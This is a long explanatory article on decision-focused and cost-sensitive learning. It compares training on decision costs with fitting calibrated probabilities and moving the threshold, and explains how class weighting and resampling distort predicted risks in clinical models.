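A delivery company choosing between routes needs to predict travel times, not classify cases as positive or negative. A forecast error matters only if it leads the company to choose a slower route. Decision-focused learning trains a predictor to minimize the cost of the decisions based on its predictions, rather than the prediction error.

The operations researchers Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas introduced a loss for this purpose, known as the "smart predict, then optimize" (SPO) loss. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, defines it as:

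SPO loss = c · w*(ĉ) − c · w*(c)

Here c is the list of actual costs (the travel times), and ĉ is the forecast of them. The decision that would be best if the forecast were correct is w*(ĉ), and the decision that was best given the actual costs is w*(c). Multiplying a decision by c gives its actual cost, so the loss is the extra cost of relying on the forecast.

Suppose route A actually takes 30 minutes and route B takes 34:

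| | Route A | Route B | Sum of squared errors | Route chosen | SPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 33 min | 32 min | 13 | B | 4 min |
| Forecast 2 | 40 min | 50 min | 356 | A | 0 |

The first forecast is within three minutes on both roads, but it ranks them in the wrong order, so the driver takes the road that is four minutes slower. The second is off by 10 and 16 minutes but ranks the roads correctly, so the driver takes the faster one.

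A single trip could be luck, so Liu also gives an example with many trips. One route always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather, measured on a scale from 0 to 8. The true relationship between conditions and cost is curved, but the model can only fit a straight line. The best-fitting line makes the company switch routes at about 4 on the scale instead of about 1, so it takes the wrong route whenever conditions are between those two points. A line that fits the data much less well, but predicts equal costs for the two routes at the right point on the scale, leads to nearly optimal decisions.

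This example depends on the curve. If the model could predict the expected cost of each route exactly, choosing the lower one would already be the best decision, and training on decisions could not improve on it. Liu says that decision-focused learning can do better when the model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true relationship however much data it sees. When the model can represent the truth, decision-focused learning tends to learn less from the same data, because its loss discards useful information by not counting how far off a forecast was when the decision was right.

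The SPO loss is also difficult to train on. Most small changes to a forecast don't change the chosen route, so the loss stays flat and then jumps when the route switches. Neural networks learn by adjusting their parameters in small steps that reduce the loss, and a flat loss doesn't show which adjustments would reduce it. Developers therefore often train on a smoother substitute, such as Elmachtoub and Grigas's SPO+ loss.

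For the clinic, the SPO loss is the cost matrix. At a cost ratio of 10, it is 10 for a missed case, 1 for a needless test and 0 for a correct decision.

### When a model can't get everything right

The statisticians David Hand and Veronica Vinciotti applied this reasoning to yes-or-no decisions in 2003, and Buja, Stuetzle and Shen developed it further in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (2005). A simple model can't match every patient's true probability, so fitting some patients better means fitting others worse. Log loss emphasizes probabilities close to 0 or 1, but a clinic mainly needs accuracy near its threshold.

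Suppose a clinic has three groups of 100 patients, with risks of 5%, 12% and 60%. A missed case costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, so the clinic should test the second and third groups. But its model, like a decision tree with a single split, can only divide the ordered groups in two, and it has to give everyone on the same side the same probability.

| | Separate off the 60% group | Separate off the 5% group |
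|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 8.5% and 60% | 5% and 36% |
| Patients flagged | 100 | 200 |
| False negatives | 17 | 5 |
| False positives | 40 | 128 |
| Total cost | 210 | 178 |
| Average log loss | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Average log loss with ill patients weighted tenfold | 1.31 | 1.51 |

Training on log loss separates the 60% group, which differs most from the others. The other two groups together contain 17 ill patients out of 200, so the model predicts a risk of 8.5% for everyone in them, just below the 9.1% threshold. The clinic therefore tests none of them and misses all 17 ill patients. The total cost is 210. Choosing the split by total cost separates the 5% group instead. The clinic then tests 88 more healthy patients but misses 12 fewer ill ones, and the total cost falls to 178.

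Recalibration can't help the first model, because its probabilities already match the observed frequencies exactly. Changing the threshold doesn't help either. The clinic could lower it and test all 300 patients, but that would cost 223. The model gives the same output to patients at 5% and patients at 12%, so the clinic can't use that output to tell them apart.

Weighting the log loss doesn't solve the problem. If each ill patient counts ten times, separating off the 60% group still gives the lower loss. The merged groups now get an output of 48%, just below the 50% cut-off, so the clinic makes the same decisions at the same cost of 210. The weights change the frequencies that the model is fitted to, but separating off the highest group still fits them best, so minimizing a loss weighted by the cost ratio is not the same as minimizing cost. Elkan's objection that rebalancing does little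 more than move the threshold is correct here, but it doesn't apply to choosing the split by total cost.

The usual algorithm for logistic regression fits the model in rounds and reweights the cases each time. Hand and Vinciotti modified it to give extra weight to cases whose current estimates were close to the threshold. Buja and colleagues showed that this amounts to training on a proper scoring rule that emphasizes thresholds around the chosen one. They call this tailoring the rule to the threshold.

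In the three-group example, separating off the 5% group gives a lower error cost for thresholds between 5% and 12%, while separating off the 60% group does so for thresholds between 12% and 60%. Log loss takes all of these thresholds into account. A rule tailored to the range from 5% to 12% would choose the split with the lower error cost for the clinic. Its outputs would still match the true risks, since 5% of patients with an output of 5% would be ill, as would 36% of those with an output of 36%. The clinic could still publish a threshold of 9.1%, from which a patient could work out the cost ratio. Tenfold weights would remove both benefits, because an output of 48% would correspond to a true risk of 8.5%.

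Altered training would be unnecessary if the model could give each group its own probability. Trained on ordinary log loss, it would predict 5%, 12% and 60%. The clinic would then apply its threshold and test the second and third groups, at the same cost of 178. Buja and colleagues therefore expect tailoring to help most with restricted models, such as linear ones, and less with flexible methods such as boosting, which adds many small trees together. This makes the argument strongest for simple scores and short decision trees, which people often choose because they are easy to read. But flexible models can also estimate probabilities poorly when the data contain little information, which may be why altered training helped in the tamoxifen example.

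### Choosing the ratio in advance

All of these methods need the costs before training begins, but officials may not know them. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) asks developers to consider whether the two errors are equally significant and who should decide on the trade-off between them. Even the same type of error can do different amounts of harm. If a model wrongly flags two people, one may be drawn further into the justice system, while the other may only receive a supportive service he didn't need. The SPO loss can require even more information, such as how long a delivery would have taken on a route the van didn't use, which the company may never find out.

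The people affected also have to agree on the costs, or accept someone's authority to set them. Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, expect many stakeholders to "adamantly disagree" about trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, and call the result a stalemate. Their trade-off is different, but there is little reason to expect more agreement about how many people a court should detain needlessly to prevent one violent crime. Hospitals that disagree about the cost ratio can still share a model that reports good probabilities, but if the ratio is part of the training loss, each hospital may need its own model.

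The costs also have to stay roughly the same for as long as the model is in use. In the three-group example, the split chosen for a cost ratio of 10 still has the lower total cost at any ratio between about 7.3 and 19, so the clinic can change its ratio slightly without needing a different model. But if it lowers the ratio to 5, that model's errors cost 153, compared with 125 for the model trained on ordinary log loss. The clinic would have to retrain the model, because it gives the same output to patients at 12% and patients at 60%, and changing the threshold can't separate them.

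## Does training on costs produce cheaper decisions?

In the three-group example, choosing the split by total cost saved the clinic money only because its model could divide the patients just once. The benefit of training on costs therefore depends largely on whether the model is misspecified, meaning too restricted to represent the true probabilities. Most real models are misspecified to some degree, so in practice the benefit depends on how much the resulting mistakes cost and whether the developer has enough data for cost training to avoid them.

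### When the costs affect only the threshold

Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) proved in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* that, with enough independent cases, training on log loss and then moving the threshold leads to the lowest-cost decisions, provided that the model can represent the true probabilities. As the number of cases grows, the parameters that minimize log loss converge to the true ones. Small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the outputs, so the model's decisions converge to those that the true probabilities would produce, which are the lowest-cost decisions for any cost ratio when the threshold is set to match it.

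This guarantee holds only as the number of cases approaches infinity. It also fails if the model is too restricted, as Dmochowski and colleagues show with a simulated example. Each case has two measurements, and positive and negative cases are equally common. The positive cases vary more on the first measurement, and the negative cases vary more on the second. The best boundary between them is a curve, but the model is limited to straight lines.

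Training on log loss fixes the slope of that line, and moving the threshold shifts the line without rotating it. But the slope that minimizes cost changes with the cost ratio. The best line when false negatives are far more costly is perpendicular to the best line when false positives are far more costly, so moving the threshold cannot turn one into the other.

Dmochowski and colleagues then trained models on samples of 10 to 10,000 cases. With 10 cases, moving the threshold led to much higher costs than the lowest-cost line, but the methods that trained on costs couldn't reliably find that line either. With 10,000 cases, a method that minimized a smoothed version of the total cost came very close to the lowest-cost line. But log loss with a moved threshold did nearly as well, even though the model was clearly misspecified, because most of the cases it got wrong were low-cost ones.

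They recommend weighted log loss as a practical substitute for total cost, which is hard to minimize directly. If the model gives probability s to the wrong class, a smooth measure of that case's cost is s multiplied by the cost of the error. The log loss, −log(1 − s), is never smaller than s, so weighted log loss is an upper limit on the smoothed cost. When s is 0.1, the log loss is 0.105, so the limit is close. When s is 0.99, the log loss is 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the training. A low upper limit doesn't guarantee decisions with the lowest total cost, and in the three-group example, weighting the log loss didn't change any of the clinic's decisions.

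### Why training on decisions needs more data

When the model is well specified, decision-focused learning can need more data than ordinary prediction to reach the same quality of decisions. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, compared the two approaches using the same family of models for both. In their simplest example, the decision-maker chooses +1 or −1, and her cost is that number multiplied by an uncertain quantity. The expected value of that quantity equals x, a known condition such as the weather, measured from −1 to 1, so she should choose −1 when x is positive and +1 when it is negative. The model is a line with the correct slope, and it only has to learn where the line crosses zero. If it puts the crossing at θ instead of 0, she chooses wrongly whenever x falls between the two, and these mistakes add θ²/2 to her average cost.

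Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, estimates the crossing point from all n observations. If the noise in the costs has a variance of 1, its average loss is 1/(2n). Decision-focused learning instead picks the crossing point that would have led to the cheapest decisions on the training data. Hu and colleagues ran 500 simulations at each of many sample sizes between 32 and 2,048. The loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/n with least squares, but more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/n^(2/3), with decision-focused learning. At those rates, cutting the loss to a tenth takes about 10 times as much data with least squares and about 32 times as much with decision-focused learning.

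Suppose two neighbouring training cases have x = 0.02 and x = 0.05. Every crossing point between them leads to the same decisions on the training data, so decision-focused learning can't distinguish between these points. Least squares can, because it also uses the size of each cost, including costs observed far from the crossing point. Without noise, least squares would find the line exactly from a single observation.

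The general result assumes that the total cost is linear in the decision, as when a driver adds up travel times along a route. It also assumes that the family of models contains the true relationship and isn't too complex, and that near-ties between options are uncommon. Without the assumption about near-ties, Hu and colleagues can only guarantee that the loss of either method falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. With it, the loss of both methods can fall faster, and ordinary prediction improves more.

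A forecast error of size e changes the decision only when the options differ by less than about e, and the loss from the wrong choice is then less than about e. If such near-ties are uncommon, the average loss is closer to e² than to e. This is also why the loss in the simple example is θ²/2.

Yes-or-no classification is a special case of this problem. Hu and colleagues drew partly on a 2007 result by Audibert and Tsybakov, who showed that estimating probabilities and applying a 50% threshold can also produce good decisions from relatively little data if few cases have probabilities near 50%.

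A similar result holds for many problems in which costs are not linear. Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, summarize a 2023 analysis by Elmachtoub and colleagues that compared the two approaches as the amount of data grows. With a well-specified model and enough data, ordinary prediction had the better distribution of losses, meaning its loss was no more likely than that of decision-focused learning to exceed any given amount. Decision-focused learning could do better when the model was misspecified.

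### How misspecification and data interact

Suppose the true relationship in the example from Hu and colleagues is slightly curved, so even with unlimited data, least squares would put the crossing at 0.1 instead of 0. This bias adds about 0.1²/2, or 0.005, to the loss per decision. With 100 observations, noise adds another 1/200, also 0.005. With 10,000 observations, noise adds only 0.00005, and nearly all of the loss comes from the bias, which more data can't remove. Decision-focused learning uses a different training loss and can find the right crossing point despite the curve, but it needs enough data for its own error, which shrinks more slowly, to fall below 0.005.

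Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, varied misspecification in three simulated tasks: packing the most valuable items within two capacity limits, finding the fastest path through a grid of 40 road segments, and choosing a portfolio from 25 stocks. The models were all linear, but the true relationship between the features and the values or costs was a polynomial. A linear model was correct when the polynomial's degree was 1. They raised the degree as high as 4 for packing, 8 for the path and 7 for stocks, and ran 20 trials.

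They compared squared error with several decision-focused losses, including SPO+ and their own new loss, WISE. WISE uses two facts about linear costs. First, doubling every forecast doesn't change which option has the lowest forecast cost, so only the relative sizes of the forecasts matter. Second, doubling every actual cost doubles the loss from a wrong choice, so cases with higher costs should count for more. If two routes take 30 and 40 minutes, WISE trains the model to output 0.6 and 0.8 and gives the case a weight of 50. If snow doubles both times, the targets stay the same and the weight rises to 100.

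On the packing task, WISE led to better decisions than squared error or the decision-focused losses, most clearly with 100 to 400 training cases and a polynomial of degree 1 or 2. On the path task, it beat the decision-focused losses when the linear model was correct and was competitive with them when it was badly misspecified. It also trained 4 to 100 times faster. Differences were smaller on the stock task, where a limit on risk makes the best portfolio change gradually with the forecasts, so small forecast errors do little harm.

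WISE is still a kind of squared error, so its success is only a weak argument for training on decisions themselves. It suggests that a developer who knows the structure of the decision can get some of the benefit by rescaling and reweighting an ordinary prediction loss. Wan and Liu tested their own method on simulated data, and independent tests on real problems would be more convincing. Like class weights, WISE makes the model's outputs less informative. A driver can tell from outputs of 0.6 and 0.8 which route is faster, but not how long either will take.

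In practice, decision-focused learning can also fail because small changes in a model's parameters barely change the decision loss. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025) found this in a portfolio problem, where the decision loss was almost flat in most directions and so gave little indication of how to improve the parameters. The natural remedy is to add the prediction loss to the decision loss, but in a budget allocation problem the two usually pushed the parameters in conflicting directions, and the prediction loss typically pushed 10 to 1,000 times harder. Simply adding them would therefore mostly train the model for prediction.

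Jeon and colleagues weight both losses equally when setting the direction of each training step and, in one version, gradually shift towards the decision loss. They report lower decision costs and steadier training on three tasks. A poor result for decision-focused learning may therefore mean only that training didn't find a good solution. That matters to researchers comparing the losses, but a company that needs a working model has a poor result either way.

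### Results on real classification data

Dmochowski and colleagues tested linear classifiers on five real datasets, using a range of artificial cost ratios. On the two small datasets, with 306 and 748 cases, training on costs was not substantially better than moving the threshold. On two larger ones, with 19,020 and 32,561 cases, the method that minimized smoothed costs did noticeably better than both a moved threshold and MetaCost, which relabels the training cases. On the fifth, which contained 41,438 recordings of brain activity, weighted log loss did about as well as the smoothed-cost method. These results fit the theory, because the models were simple and training on costs helped when there was enough data.

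They also used records of 1,000 past loan applicants at a German bank. For each applicant, the bank could lend the money or put it in a risk-free government bond. The value of each loan depended on its terms and on whether the borrower repaid it, so the costs of errors varied between applicants and came from the problem itself. The table shows the average profit per applicant, in Deutsche Marks, compared with buying the bond:

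| Training method | Average profit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, with the threshold moved | 3.0 | 18.1 |
| Weighted log loss | 19.8 | 14.7 |
| Smoothed cost | 21.2 | 11.9 |

Dmochowski and colleagues report that both cost-trained methods were significantly better than moving the threshold (p < 0.01). But they used a sign test, which counts how often one method does better than the other but not by how much. The averages are very uncertain, and the gap of about 17 marks between the first two methods is about as large as their standard errors. These results suggest that training on costs improved decisions more often than it worsened them, but they are little help in estimating how much money the bank would gain.

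### When recalibration is enough

A clinic with a disappointing model needs to know whether it can fix the model's outputs or has to retrain it. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) divides the extra cost of basing decisions on a model's outputs instead of the true probabilities into two parts. Recalibration can remove the part caused by miscalibration. The other part remains because the model gives the same output to people whose true probabilities differ.

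For miscalibration, the excess cost per person is

(C_FP + C_FN) × |c − t|

if recalibration would change the decision, and zero otherwise. Here t is the threshold and c is the actual share of positives among people with the same output. At a cost ratio of 10, suppose the clinic's model outputs 6% for patients of whom 12% are ill. The clinic doesn't test them, although it should, and the excess cost is 11 × (0.12 − 0.091), or 0.32 needless tests per patient. If the output were 10%, the model would still be miscalibrated, but the clinic would test these patients anyway and the excess cost would be zero.

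The second part depends on how much the true probabilities vary among people with the same output. Perez-Lebel and colleagues proved that the excess cost can't exceed

½ × (C_FP + C_FN) × (√(V + d²) − d)

where V is the variance of the true probabilities and d is the distance between the recalibrated output and the threshold. They obtained this limit by finding the most expensive way to spread the probabilities for a given average and variance. The variance does the most harm near the threshold, because there it can easily put people on the wrong side. The table compares two groups with the same variance, at a cost ratio of 10:

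| Recalibrated output | True probabilities | Actual excess cost per patient | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | half 5%, half 12% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 40% | half 36.5%, half 43.5% | 0 | 0.01 |

The first row is the merged group from the three-group example, where recalibration couldn't help. In the second row, everyone is well above the threshold, so the clinic should test them all and it does no harm that the model treats them alike.

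A clinic doesn't know its patients' true probabilities, but it can estimate how much they vary among patients with the same output. It divides these patients into subgroups based on their records and compares the rate of positives in each. This tends to underestimate the variance, because patients within a subgroup also differ.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested their estimates on hate-speech detection with 6 pretrained language models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds between 1% and 99%. Their estimate of the first part accounted for 88% of the variation in how much isotonic regression, a flexible form of recalibration, improved decisions. Standard measures of calibration error predicted that improvement poorly, because many miscalibrated outputs still lead to the right decision. Their estimate of the second part accounted for about half of the variation in the further gains from more extensive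 training, such as retraining the last layer. Calibration error, the Brier score and the AUC each accounted for no more than about a tenth of that variation.

More elaborate recalibration methods didn't improve decisions more than isotonic regression did, and they took at least ten times as long to run. Further training did improve decisions, but it sometimes took far more computing time. One method, which trained boosted trees on the model's output together with its input, needed about ten million times as much as isotonic regression.

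These results weaken the argument for putting costs into the loss when recalibration isn't enough. In such cases the model has failed to distinguish people whose risks differ, and training can correct that without using costs. In these experiments, further training improved the probabilities, and the costs still entered only through the threshold. The clinic in the three-group example doesn't need to train on costs if its tree can make a second split. But if the tree has to keep to one split, for example because doctors apply the rule by hand, choosing that split by total cost is better.

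### When the costs are uncertain

Developers who train on costs often have only a rough idea of what those costs will be. In *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning* (Komisarenko, 2026), a University of Tartu doctoral thesis, the developer describes this uncertainty with a probability distribution over decision thresholds. Averaging the cost of errors over this distribution gives a proper scoring rule that emphasizes the thresholds the developer considers likely. The user learns the actual costs later and sets the threshold to match.

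Training on the distribution of costs that will apply when the model is in use was rarely the best choice in an experiment by Komisarenko, and often wasn't competitive. The experiment trained neural networks to tell apart pairs of image classes, such as birds and frogs, and compared 63 training losses across 99 distributions of costs and six pairs of classes. The loss that did well most often ranked among the top ten for 53% of the cost distributions. It concentrated on thresholds between roughly 36% and 64%, which suit users who consider the two errors about equally bad, but it also did well for many users with more unequal costs.

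On a pneumonia dataset, with costs that put the average threshold at 10%, the cost-based loss did 3% worse than the best standard loss. But after recalibration, networks trained on the cost-based loss had a lower log loss on all six image pairs than networks trained on log loss itself. Their accuracy was also higher on all six, for example 74.7% compared with 72.2% on birds and frogs. This suggests that the loss helped the networks learn from limited data, and that the match between training costs and actual costs mattered less.

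The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new loss, because Komisarenko selected it from 63 candidates using validation data from the same six pairs, while plain log loss has no such settings to tune. Across nine datasets, the new loss's advantage was statistically significant over log loss but not over two other common losses. The classes were balanced or mildly unbalanced, so the results may not apply to rare diseases or violent crimes. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers should tailor the loss to the costs they expect. Buja and colleagues had predicted that tailoring would help less with flexible models, and neural networks are very flexible.

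Even if the clinic is still unsure of the costs when it makes the decision, that alone is no reason to put them into the loss, because it can use the average cost. If a needless test costs 1 and a missed case is equally likely to cost 10 or 20, a missed case costs 15 on average. The expected cost of not testing a patient who has the disease with probability p is then 15 × p. The clinic can use a cost ratio of 15 and test when p is above 1/16, or 6.25%.

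### What separates the cases

The best argument for training on costs applies to simple models. Dmochowski and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited data, training a flexible model on log loss and moving the threshold would give the lowest possible cost. With limited data, a flexible model may fit noise. In their brain-activity dataset, only 830 of the 41,438 recordings were positive. When the rare class is also the costly one, the number of useful cases is closer to 830 than to 41,438, and the developer may have to choose a simpler model. She then has to decide whether to use its few parameters to fit the probabilities or to get the costly cases right.

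The same shortage of data makes training on costs riskier, because large weights make the model depend heavily on a few costly cases. Training on costs therefore helps only when the model is too simple for the problem and there is enough data to find the better decisions, and the small datasets didn't have enough. Tan and colleagues did find clear advantages with little data in transport and portfolio problems, but they changed the decision rule as well as the training. Ordinary linear optimization puts everything on the option that looks cheapest, so a tiny forecast error can reverse the decision. Their rule spreads the decision across several options, and the model is trained for that rule. This works for decisions that can be divided, such as splitting a shipment between two routes, but not for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to test a patient.

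What a model has to predict also depends on the decision. Liu discusses the newsvendor problem, in which a seller has to order stock before knowing the demand. Suppose a bakery expects to sell either 50 or 150 loaves, with equal probability, and loses $1 on each unsold loaf and $3 on each missed sale. A perfect forecast of average demand is 100 loaves, but baking 100 has an expected loss of $100, compared with $50 for baking 150. Decision-focused learning would avoid this mistake, but so would predicting the probability of each level of demand. Yes-or-no outcomes don't have this problem, because a single probability describes them completely. In classification, decision-focused learning therefore lacks one of the advantages it has over predicting averages in other problems.

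Training on costs also makes more sense when the costs are stable and well understood. A delivery company that measures cost in minutes, records travel times on every route and uses a simple forecasting model has good reason to train that model on the costs of the decisions it leads to. Hospitals that share a flexible model but disagree about the cost ratio are better off with good probabilities.

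## What cost weighting does to predicted probabilities

When the clinic counted each ill patient ten times in training, a patient with a 6% risk of disease got an output of 39%. To see why, suppose a patient's true risk is p and the developer gives positive cases a weight of w. If the model outputs q, the expected weighted log loss is

−w × p × log(q) − (1 − p) × log(1 − q).

This is lowest where wp/q equals (1 − p)/(1 − q), so a model that minimizes the loss outputs

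q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

In terms of odds, q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p), so the weight multiplies every patient's odds by w. With a weight of 10, the outputs are:

| True risk | Output |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 2% | 17% |
| 9.1% | 50% |
| 24% | 76% |
| 60% | 94% |

At a cost ratio of 10, the clinic's threshold is a risk of 9.1%, which the weights raise to 50%, the standard cut-off. The distortion is largest at a true risk of 24%, where the output is 52 percentage points too high. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) proved in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* that the same formula holds for a broad class of proper scoring rules, so training on a weighted Brier score would not avoid the problem. Because the formula keeps patients in the same order, a developer who checks only the AUC will not notice the distortion.

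Resampling has the same effect. Many developers resample until the training data contain as many positives as negatives, which corresponds to weighting each positive by the original number of negatives per positive. If 5% of patients are ill, that weight is 19, and a patient with the average risk of 5% gets a predicted probability of 50%.

### Undoing the weight

Anyone who knows the weight can reverse the calculation:

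p = q / (q + w(1 − q)).

With a weight of 10, an output of 39% becomes 6% again, and 17% becomes 2%.

Caplin and colleagues tested this on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which were labelled as showing pneumonia. They trained neural networks with positive weights of 1, 9 and 99. At a weight of 99, an X-ray with a 1% chance of pneumonia should get an output of 50%. Only the unweighted networks were calibrated, but the weighted networks' outputs followed the formula closely, and applying its inverse brought them back to the observed rates. The researchers averaged the outputs of 80 networks for each X-ray. They think this probably helped because single networks are often overconfident. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, proposed a similar correction for models trained on balanced data. In simulations and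 on data from a stroke trial, it generally improved calibration and left the AUC unchanged.

The inverse needs the weight, so it is no help to an outsider if nobody recorded how the developer weighted or resampled the data. It can also fail when the model is too restricted. Suppose a logistic regression has to fit the patients in the three-group example with log-odds that rise in equal steps from group to group. The true log-odds rise in unequal steps, so the model can't match all three risks:

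| | 5% group | 12% group | 60% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output without weights | 2.8% | 16.5% | 57.8% |
| Output with a weight of 10 | 27.3% | 67.7% | 92.1% |
| Weighted output after the inverse | 3.6% | 17.3% | 53.9% |

The inverse removes most of the distortion but does not recover the unweighted model, because the weights changed the curve the regression fit.

A very flexible model can memorize its training data and output probabilities near 0 or 1 for the cases it has seen. Multiplying such extreme odds by 10 hardly changes the probabilities. The weights may then shift the model's predictions for new patients by less than the formula implies, so inverting the formula would overcorrect them.

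Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, also warn that the inverse doesn't account for a model's own errors. Developers often use Platt scaling instead, but Phelps and colleagues proved that its usual form can't correct a model that fits its undersampled data perfectly. This is because undersampling shifts the log-odds by a constant, while Platt scaling usually fits its curve to the predicted probability itself. Fitting the curve to the log-odds solves this problem.

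### What balancing did to clinical models

A weight of w adds ln(w) to every patient's log-odds. Medical researchers measure such shifts with the calibration intercept, the amount they must add to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average. The intercept is 0 for a calibrated model and should be −ln(w) for a weighted one. Researchers also report the calibration slope, which is below 1 if the outputs are too extreme and above 1 if they are too close to the average.

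Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, simulated 24 scenarios 2,000 times each. They trained logistic regressions on the original data and on data balanced by undersampling (discarding negatives), oversampling (duplicating positives) or SMOTE (creating artificial positives by interpolating between real ones). Balancing didn't systematically improve the AUC, but it shifted the median intercept to −4.5 or lower when 1% of patients had the outcome, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −0.7 or lower at 30%. The formula gives −4.6, −2.2 and −0.8. Correcting only the intercept brought almost all the medians to within 0.07 of zero.

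The same pattern appeared in data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of whom had malignant ones. The AUC was about 0.80 with or without balancing, but balancing lowered the calibration intercept from about 0.05 to between −1.3 and −1.5. At a 50% cut-off, the model trained on the original data found only about 30% of the cancers. Results like this are a common reason for balancing, but lowering the cut-off to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training data, worked about as well. With either method, the models found 69% to 75% of the cancers and correctly classified 74% to 78% of the benign tumours.

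*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the simulations to six algorithms, including random forests and boosted trees. Across 18 scenarios, models trained on the original data were generally calibrated at least as well as those trained on balanced data. When only 2% of patients had the outcome, balancing helped random forests and support vector machines rank patients slightly better, but it made boosted trees worse.

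Recalibration worked less well for Carriero and colleagues than in the earlier study. They corrected only the intercept. This correction divides everyone's odds by the same number, so it can't fix a wrong slope. Even after it, balanced models were rarely better calibrated than ordinary ones. Random forests trained on oversampled data were an exception to the general pattern. They often stayed well calibrated in the simulations, but still overestimated risk on real intensive care records.

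In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested the same three balancing methods on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They trained existing and new models on the original and balanced data, then tested them on held-out patients. The typical change in AUC was a drop of 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, while the Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. For one model of coronary artery disease, balancing raised the Brier score from 0.089 to about 0.20, which is much worse than the score of about 0.10 from giving every patient the average risk of 11.1%.

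The formula predicts many of their calibration intercepts well:

| Outcome and model | Share with outcome | Intercept from the formula | After undersampling | After oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 |
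| Undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.51 | −1.36 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 |

The last two models shifted far less after oversampling than the formula predicts. Their calibration slopes also fell, to 0.62 and 0.66, so their outputs were too extreme. Both results would be expected if the models had partly memorized the duplicated patients. An auditor who used the inverse formula to correct the 48-hour model for oversampling would underestimate the odds of death by a factor of about eight. The formula was also very inaccurate in some other cases, such as a model of weekly hypoglycaemia.

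In a sepsis dataset, the models predicted survival, the more common outcome at 92.6%. Balancing therefore lowered the predicted probabilities, and the intercept was +2.5, as the formula implies. For a patient with a 93% chance of surviving, the balanced models would have predicted about 50%.

Andersen and colleagues did not test recalibration, so their results don't show how much of the miscalibration a developer could correct. One of their baseline models, which predicted cardiovascular death and was trained on the supposedly original data, may also have included class weights already. It had a calibration intercept of −3.30 and a Brier score of 0.201, although only about 3% of patients had the outcome. At that prevalence, balancing the classes would cause an intercept of about −3.5.

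### Who else uses the output

The distortion matters most when someone reads the output as a risk. A patient with a 2% risk may agree to an unpleasant procedure if her doctor tells her the risk is 17%. A judge could also mistake a defendant's distorted score for the actual risk. Sorting people correctly into high and low risk does not help someone who needs to know how high the risk is.

Cost weighting can also mislead planners. Of the clinic's 1,000 patients, 50 had the disease, and the calibrated probabilities for all 1,000 add up to 50. With a weight of 10, the outputs for the three groups become 9%, 39% and 82%, and the total over all patients rises to about 224. A hospital that planned treatment places from this total would provide for more than four times as many patients as had the disease.

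A second user who applies a threshold to the weighted outputs also unknowingly applies the first user's costs. Suppose another hospital borrows the clinic's weighted model, considers a missed case 5 times as bad as a needless test, and so sets its threshold at 1/6, or 16.7%. A patient with a true risk of 2% has an output of 16.9%, so the hospital tests her. It is in effect using a cost ratio of 50, because its own ratio of 5 is multiplied by the clinic's weight of 10.

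In the ovarian cancer data, balancing gave the cancers a weight of about 4.2, so by the formula a 30% threshold on the balanced models would refer women whose true risk was only about 9%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that the balanced models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% or more. For doctors who would choose those thresholds, using the models was worse than referring nobody for specialist treatment.

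### If only the decision matters

Miscalibration may do no harm if a system only tells the clinic whether to test a patient, and nobody sees or reuses the model's output. Perez-Lebel and colleagues proved that moving the threshold can remove the whole cost of miscalibration, as long as patients with higher outputs are never less likely to have the disease. For a flexible model trained with a weight of w, the right threshold for a user with a cost ratio of r is w/(w + r), which is 50% when w and r are both 10.

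The clinic could therefore switch to a cost ratio of 20 without retraining its weighted model, by lowering the cut-off from 50% to 33%. But it would have to know the weight and trust the formula, and then it could just as easily convert the outputs back to probabilities. When the weight is unknown, Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that finding the right cut-off takes as much work as recalibrating the model, because both require estimating the true risk at each output.

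Weighting could still be worthwhile if it helped the model learn to tell positive cases from negative ones. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this in complex models. They chose a separate threshold for each model, so the gains didn't come simply from a better threshold. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of positives a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. On sentences about drug side effects, weighting raised the F1 score of BERT, a pretrained language model, from 0.743 to 0.758, and oversampling raised it to 0.780. Weighting also helped a random forest predict deaths in intensive care, but it made logistic regression worse on the same records.

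These gains are uncertain, since BERT's scores typically varied by about 0.03 between training runs. Chen and colleagues also didn't measure calibration. A developer who wants both the gains and usable probabilities would have to recalibrate the model and check that the gains remained.

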